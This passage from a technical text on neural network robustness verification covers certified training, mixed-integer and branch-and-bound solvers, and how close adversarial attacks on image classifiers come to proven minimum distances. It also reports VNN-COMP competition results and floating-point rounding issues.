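The triangle relaxation introduces error only at unstable ReLUs, and the error is small if their inputs barely cross zero. Training can make unstable ReLUs rarer. Kolter and Wong's backward-pass bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so they use it as the training loss. Training then lowers the worst loss over the whole relaxed set, not only the loss at the adversarial examples an attack finds. On MNIST, they trained a convolutional network with a proven test error below 8.4% against every change of ℓ∞ size up to 0.1. They considered computing the ranges of the hidden units the least scalable part of the method, and left open how to extend it to ImageNet.

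The networks of Salman and colleagues show the benefit and the drawback of training on the relaxed bound. At radius 0.1, the network trained this way has a true robust error of 14.45%, and the best linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 17.24%. The exact solver also finished on every image. This network is more robust than the adversarially trained one of the same size, whose robust error is at least 16.25%, and its error on unaltered images is only 0.76 percentage points higher. But the error on unaltered images rises to 15.72% at radius 0.2 and to 39.22% at 0.3, where the relaxation is almost exact.

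These are 2019 results for small networks, but the problem has persisted. Baader and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a "wide and poorly understood accuracy gap" remained between certifiably robust networks and ordinary ones. All the leading training methods then used interval bounds, the loosest relaxation in the table for the triangle graph. Interval training strongly restricts the weights and severely reduces accuracy, yet it consistently gave better results than training with tighter relaxations.

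One explanation, which Baader and colleagues take from earlier work, is that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise. Another is that networks with tight relaxed bounds can't represent the functions that accurate classification needs. Their theorem about the maximum of two inputs supports the second explanation, but only for exact bounds. An earlier result they cite shows that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain with interval bounds that are correct to within any chosen error. However, these networks may be very large, and training may not find them. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations instead, but they haven't tested this.

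A network that is easy to certify with one relaxation may be hard to certify with another. Maleki and Adibi's MNIST network was trained with a semidefinite method that differed from both verifiers they later applied to it. At most 48% of the images were robust at the radius they tested. The linear verifier certified 14% of all the images and the semidefinite one 22%, and together they left up to 12% undecided.

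## Exact search, and how close attacks come to the true minimum

An exact solver removes the error of the triangle relaxation by considering both states of each unstable ReLU. It uses relaxations to rule out most combinations without trying them individually. Researchers have used the resulting proven minimum distance to measure how much farther away the adversarial examples found by attacks are.

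### One ReLU as a yes-or-no variable

A mixed-integer program is a linear or quadratic program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let a be the input of an unstable ReLU and z its output, with l ≤ a ≤ u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the ReLU with a variable p that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

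z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·p, z ≤ a − l(1 − p).

If p = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0, the second requires a ≤ 0, and the fourth holds because a ≥ l. If p = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal a, the first requires a ≥ 0, and the third holds because a ≤ u. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and p indicates whether it is on.

The only non-convex constraint now is that p must be a whole number. If p could be any number between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities would together allow z to be as large as u(a − l)/(u − l), which gives the triangle relaxation.

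In the one-input network with the score −x + 6·max(0, x − 1), an attack from x = 0 finds an adversarial example at x = −2, so the solver only has to consider x between −2 and 2. The nearest solution with p = 0 is x = −2, and the nearest with p = 1 is x = 1.6, which is the true minimum.

With a fractional p, z can be as large as (x + 2)/4. The relaxed score at x = 0 can then reach 3, more than the 2 needed to change the class, so the relaxation gives a useless lower bound of 0 on the distance. If x is limited to between −1.6 and 1.6, l and u are tighter, and the same relaxation gives a lower bound of exactly 1.6.

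Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of tight ranges on a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They removed one feature of their solver at a time. The last column gives the number of linear programs solved during the search.

| Version of the solver | Mean time per image | Mean number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.5 s | 1.9 |
| Ranges computed for all legal images, not only those in the ball | 58 s | 650 |
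| Same limit M used above and below, in place of l and u | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The second row excludes about an hour spent computing ranges that the solver could reuse for every image. In the third row, M is the larger of −l and u, so a ReLU with the range −0.1 to 1 is treated as having the range −1 to 1, and the maximum error of its triangle rises from 0.09 to 0.5.

Computing tight ranges also takes time, so the solver starts with interval bounds. It solves a linear program for a ReLU's range only if those bounds don't determine whether the ReLU is active or inactive. This halved the total time.

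### Branch and bound

To decide whether a ball contains an adversarial example, a branch-and-bound solver works as follows:

1. It relaxes the whole problem and computes an upper bound on the margin loss. If the bound is negative, the ball contains no adversarial example and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, it looks for an adversarial example with an ordinary attack, or tests the input from the relaxed solution on the real network.
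3. If it finds none, it picks an unstable ReLU and creates two branches, one with a ≥ 0 and one with a ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each branch, so its triangle is no longer needed. The new condition may also narrow the ranges of other ReLUs and make some of them stable.
4. It computes a new bound for each branch, discards the branches with a negative bound and splits the others again.

The search always ends, because a branch without unstable ReLUs is a convex problem that a solver can solve exactly. With k unstable ReLUs, there can be up to 2^k such branches. To find the minimum distance directly, the solver computes a lower bound on the distance in each branch and discards the branch if the bound shows that it can't contain a closer adversarial example than the best one found so far.

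For the triangle graph at radius 0.2, the relaxed maximum is 1.2, above the threshold of 1 where the class changes, and the true maximum is 0.8, below it. Splitting on whether x₁ ≥ x₂ fixes the on/off states of both ReLUs for one edge, but the relaxed maximum stays at 1.2 in both branches. It falls to 0.8 only when a branch fixes the order of all three values. There are six possible orders, so the search ends with six branches rather than one for each of the 64 on/off patterns of six ReLUs.

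The number of branches grows quickly as the radius approaches the true distance. Suppose a graph consists of ten separate triangles and the class changes at τ = 10. The minimum ℓ∞ distance is still ¼. Each triangle contributes up to 6ε to the bound until a branch fixes its order, and up to 4ε afterwards. The search can discard a branch once the branch's total bound is below 10.

| Radius ε | Triangles to put in order | Final branches |
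|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.175 | 2 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 46,656 |
| 0.225 | 8 | 1,679,616 |
| 0.24 | 10 | 60,466,176 |

Certifying two thirds of the true distance takes almost no computation here, but certifying 96% takes 60 million branches. A solver can avoid this branching with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. In this example, limiting the three edges of each triangle to a total of 4ε certifies every radius below ¼ without branching.

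### Why the search often ends early

In trained networks, most ReLUs are stable within a small ball. The table shows averages per image for four of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested. They stopped the solver after 20 minutes, so the hardest images could have needed more linear programs than the last column shows.

| Network and ℓ∞ radius | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Mean number of programs | Largest number |
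|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained on a relaxed bound, 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 1.9 | 1,387 |
| Same design, adversarial training, 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 750 | 50,360 |
| Digits, one hidden layer, semidefinite training, 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 4,641 | 29,887 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on a relaxed bound, 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 41 | 5,022 |

For the first network, 121 unstable ReLUs allow more than 10^36 combinations, but the solver decided over 95% of the images without splitting. The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty. The solver timed out on 16% of the images for the network with 500 ReLUs, but on only 0.31% for the one with 107,496.

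Small changes to the weights can also make a network easier to verify. In the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's, and rescaled the rest. The share of images left undecided fell from 16% to 3%, while the error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack against proven minima

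Carlini and colleagues compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with minimum distances proven by Reluplex. Their digit classifier had three layers of 24 hidden neurons, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, they searched for the nearest adversarial example with each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 searches. They repeated these searches for a second distance and for an adversarially trained copy of the network. The table covers only the searches that Reluplex finished.

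| Training | Distance | Searches finished | Attack, average | Proven minimum, average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentage gaps of the individual searches, so it differs from the gap between the two averages. Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the second row because only six searches finished.

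In many individual searches, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. For one image of a 9, the gap ranged from 21% to 47%, depending on the target label. Carlini and colleagues found that in the most extreme cases the gradient first led away from the nearest adversarial example, as it does in the one-input network. The attack found the proven minimum when it started with a small step towards it, but random initial steps didn't help much.

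The finished searches are not a random sample. For the ordinary network in ℓ∞ distance, the attack's average distance was 0.042 on the 38 finished searches and 0.063 on all 90, so it was about 0.078 on the other 52. The 12% gap therefore comes from cases where the attack tended to find closer adversarial examples, and the gap for the other cases is unknown.

Researchers can also use proven minima to test a defence without relying on any attack. Across the 35 searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum ℓ∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. In seven of these searches, it reduced the distance, by 12.8% on average.

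### Projected gradient descent on larger networks

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results for whole test sets. The table shows their digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, which was trained separately for each radius on a relaxed bound. The solver determined whether each image had an adversarial example within the radius. At radius 0.1, this took about ten hours on eight processors.

| ℓ∞ radius | Error on unaltered images | Robust error found by PGD | Exact robust error |
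|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At radius 0.1, PGD's error rate is 0.27 percentage points below the exact one. Both rates presumably include images that the network mislabels without any change. If so, PGD misses about 11% of the correctly labelled images that have an adversarial example within radius 0.1, and about 43% of those that have one within radius 0.4.

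PGD usually succeeded when the minimum distance was small, and failed more often as that distance approached the radius. The 100-ring network showed the same pattern. The analysis by distance used a single random start per image. More restarts, or later attacks such as AutoAttack, might have found some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed.

### From small networks to large ones

These experiments suggest that on small digit classifiers, a good attack usually comes close to the minimum distance, though it can be far off for a particular image. They don't provide an error margin for larger networks, because researchers can only compare attacks with the true minimum on networks that a solver can handle. Many of these are small, or trained in a way that makes proofs easier but often greatly reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, for example, mislabels 73% of unaltered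 images.

The difficulty of a proof is also a poor guide to the quality of an attack. On the ten triangles, sign-gradient ascent reaches the true maximum from almost every random start, because it always moves the highest and lowest values of each triangle apart. Yet the basic solver may need 60 million branches to prove that nothing better exists. On the 100 rings, the proof needs no branching, but gradient attacks miss the minimum. So if a solver fails on a large network, the attack's result may be close to the minimum or far from it.

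### What solvers can decide in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared solvers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem has a network, a set of inputs, a time limit and a property to check, such as "every image in this ball keeps its label". Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

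The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and left about 6% open. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

The best tools in both years combined branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors (GPUs). In α,β-CROWN, α stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines in the relaxation, and β for the multipliers that handle splits without a linear program. In a branch where a ReLU's input a must be at least 0, the margin loss is at most the margin loss plus β·a for any β ≥ 0, so an upper bound on this sum also bounds the margin loss. The solver bounds the sum over the whole ball and uses gradient steps to find a β that makes the bound small. A GPU can process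 thousands of branches at once.

One competition entry, SuperSimple, shows how much branching contributes. It runs PGD, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. Part of the difference may be because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

The overall share of 6% depends heavily on the choice of questions. Almost a third of them concern small sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 questions, and some of these change just one pixel. The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks:

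| Benchmark | Networks | Questions | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 ReLUs | 186 | 100% |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | seven layers of 250 ReLUs | 180 | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17 to 19 convolutional layers | 200 | 80% |
| Certified training | convolutional, trained for certification | 60 | 63% |

Ladner and colleagues note that verifying the networks in the first row originally took between seconds and days, and that some questions were never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 questions within about two minutes each. The other rows don't show how often a solver would fail on a random image, because the CIFAR-100 questions leave out images that a basic linear bound could certify, and the last benchmark deliberately includes many hard cases.

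For the networks in that last benchmark, there are also results for 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Overall, α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided. The results for two CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 were:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

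At a radius of 2/255, exact verification can't yet determine which of these two networks is more robust. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but if all the undecided images are robust, its robust accuracy is 72.6% and the wider network's is 74.6%.

### Using more processors

Large networks can also exceed the memory of a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapted two methods used to train large models so that they work with α,β-CROWN, and tested them on two GPUs.

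The first method divides both the weights and the calculations between the GPUs. It halved peak memory use on a very wide network, but it relies on interval bounds for some hidden layers. On a network with six layers, the interval bounds made the output bounds too loose by more than 700 units, so they were valid but useless. The second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the solver needs it. It produces the same bounds as a single GPU, and it cut peak memory use by 34–39% on wide networks.

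That saving disappears during branch and bound. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the adjustable slopes for all the branches took up about 1.5 gigabytes, and the second method doesn't divide the slopes among the GPUs. Peak memory was slightly higher than on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes next, and spreading the branches over several GPUs to save time. But in the worst case, every additional undecided ReLU doubles the number of branches, so a thousandfold increase in computing power would allow only about ten more.

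### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation. Suppose a hidden unit adds 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, whose true sum is 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding the first two numbers gives 16,777,216, so the total is 0. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, the total is 1. The same network can therefore give different outputs on different hardware or software, and a property proved for the real-valued network may not hold for the deployed one.

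A verifier can have this problem even if it accounts for its own rounding errors. Attila Szász and colleagues argued in 2025 that such a verifier bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, which may differ from the deployed network's output.

The competition had to allow for rounding in its rules. In 2026, a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise tools that claimed a proof. In these cases, a proof and a counterexample could both earn points on the same question.
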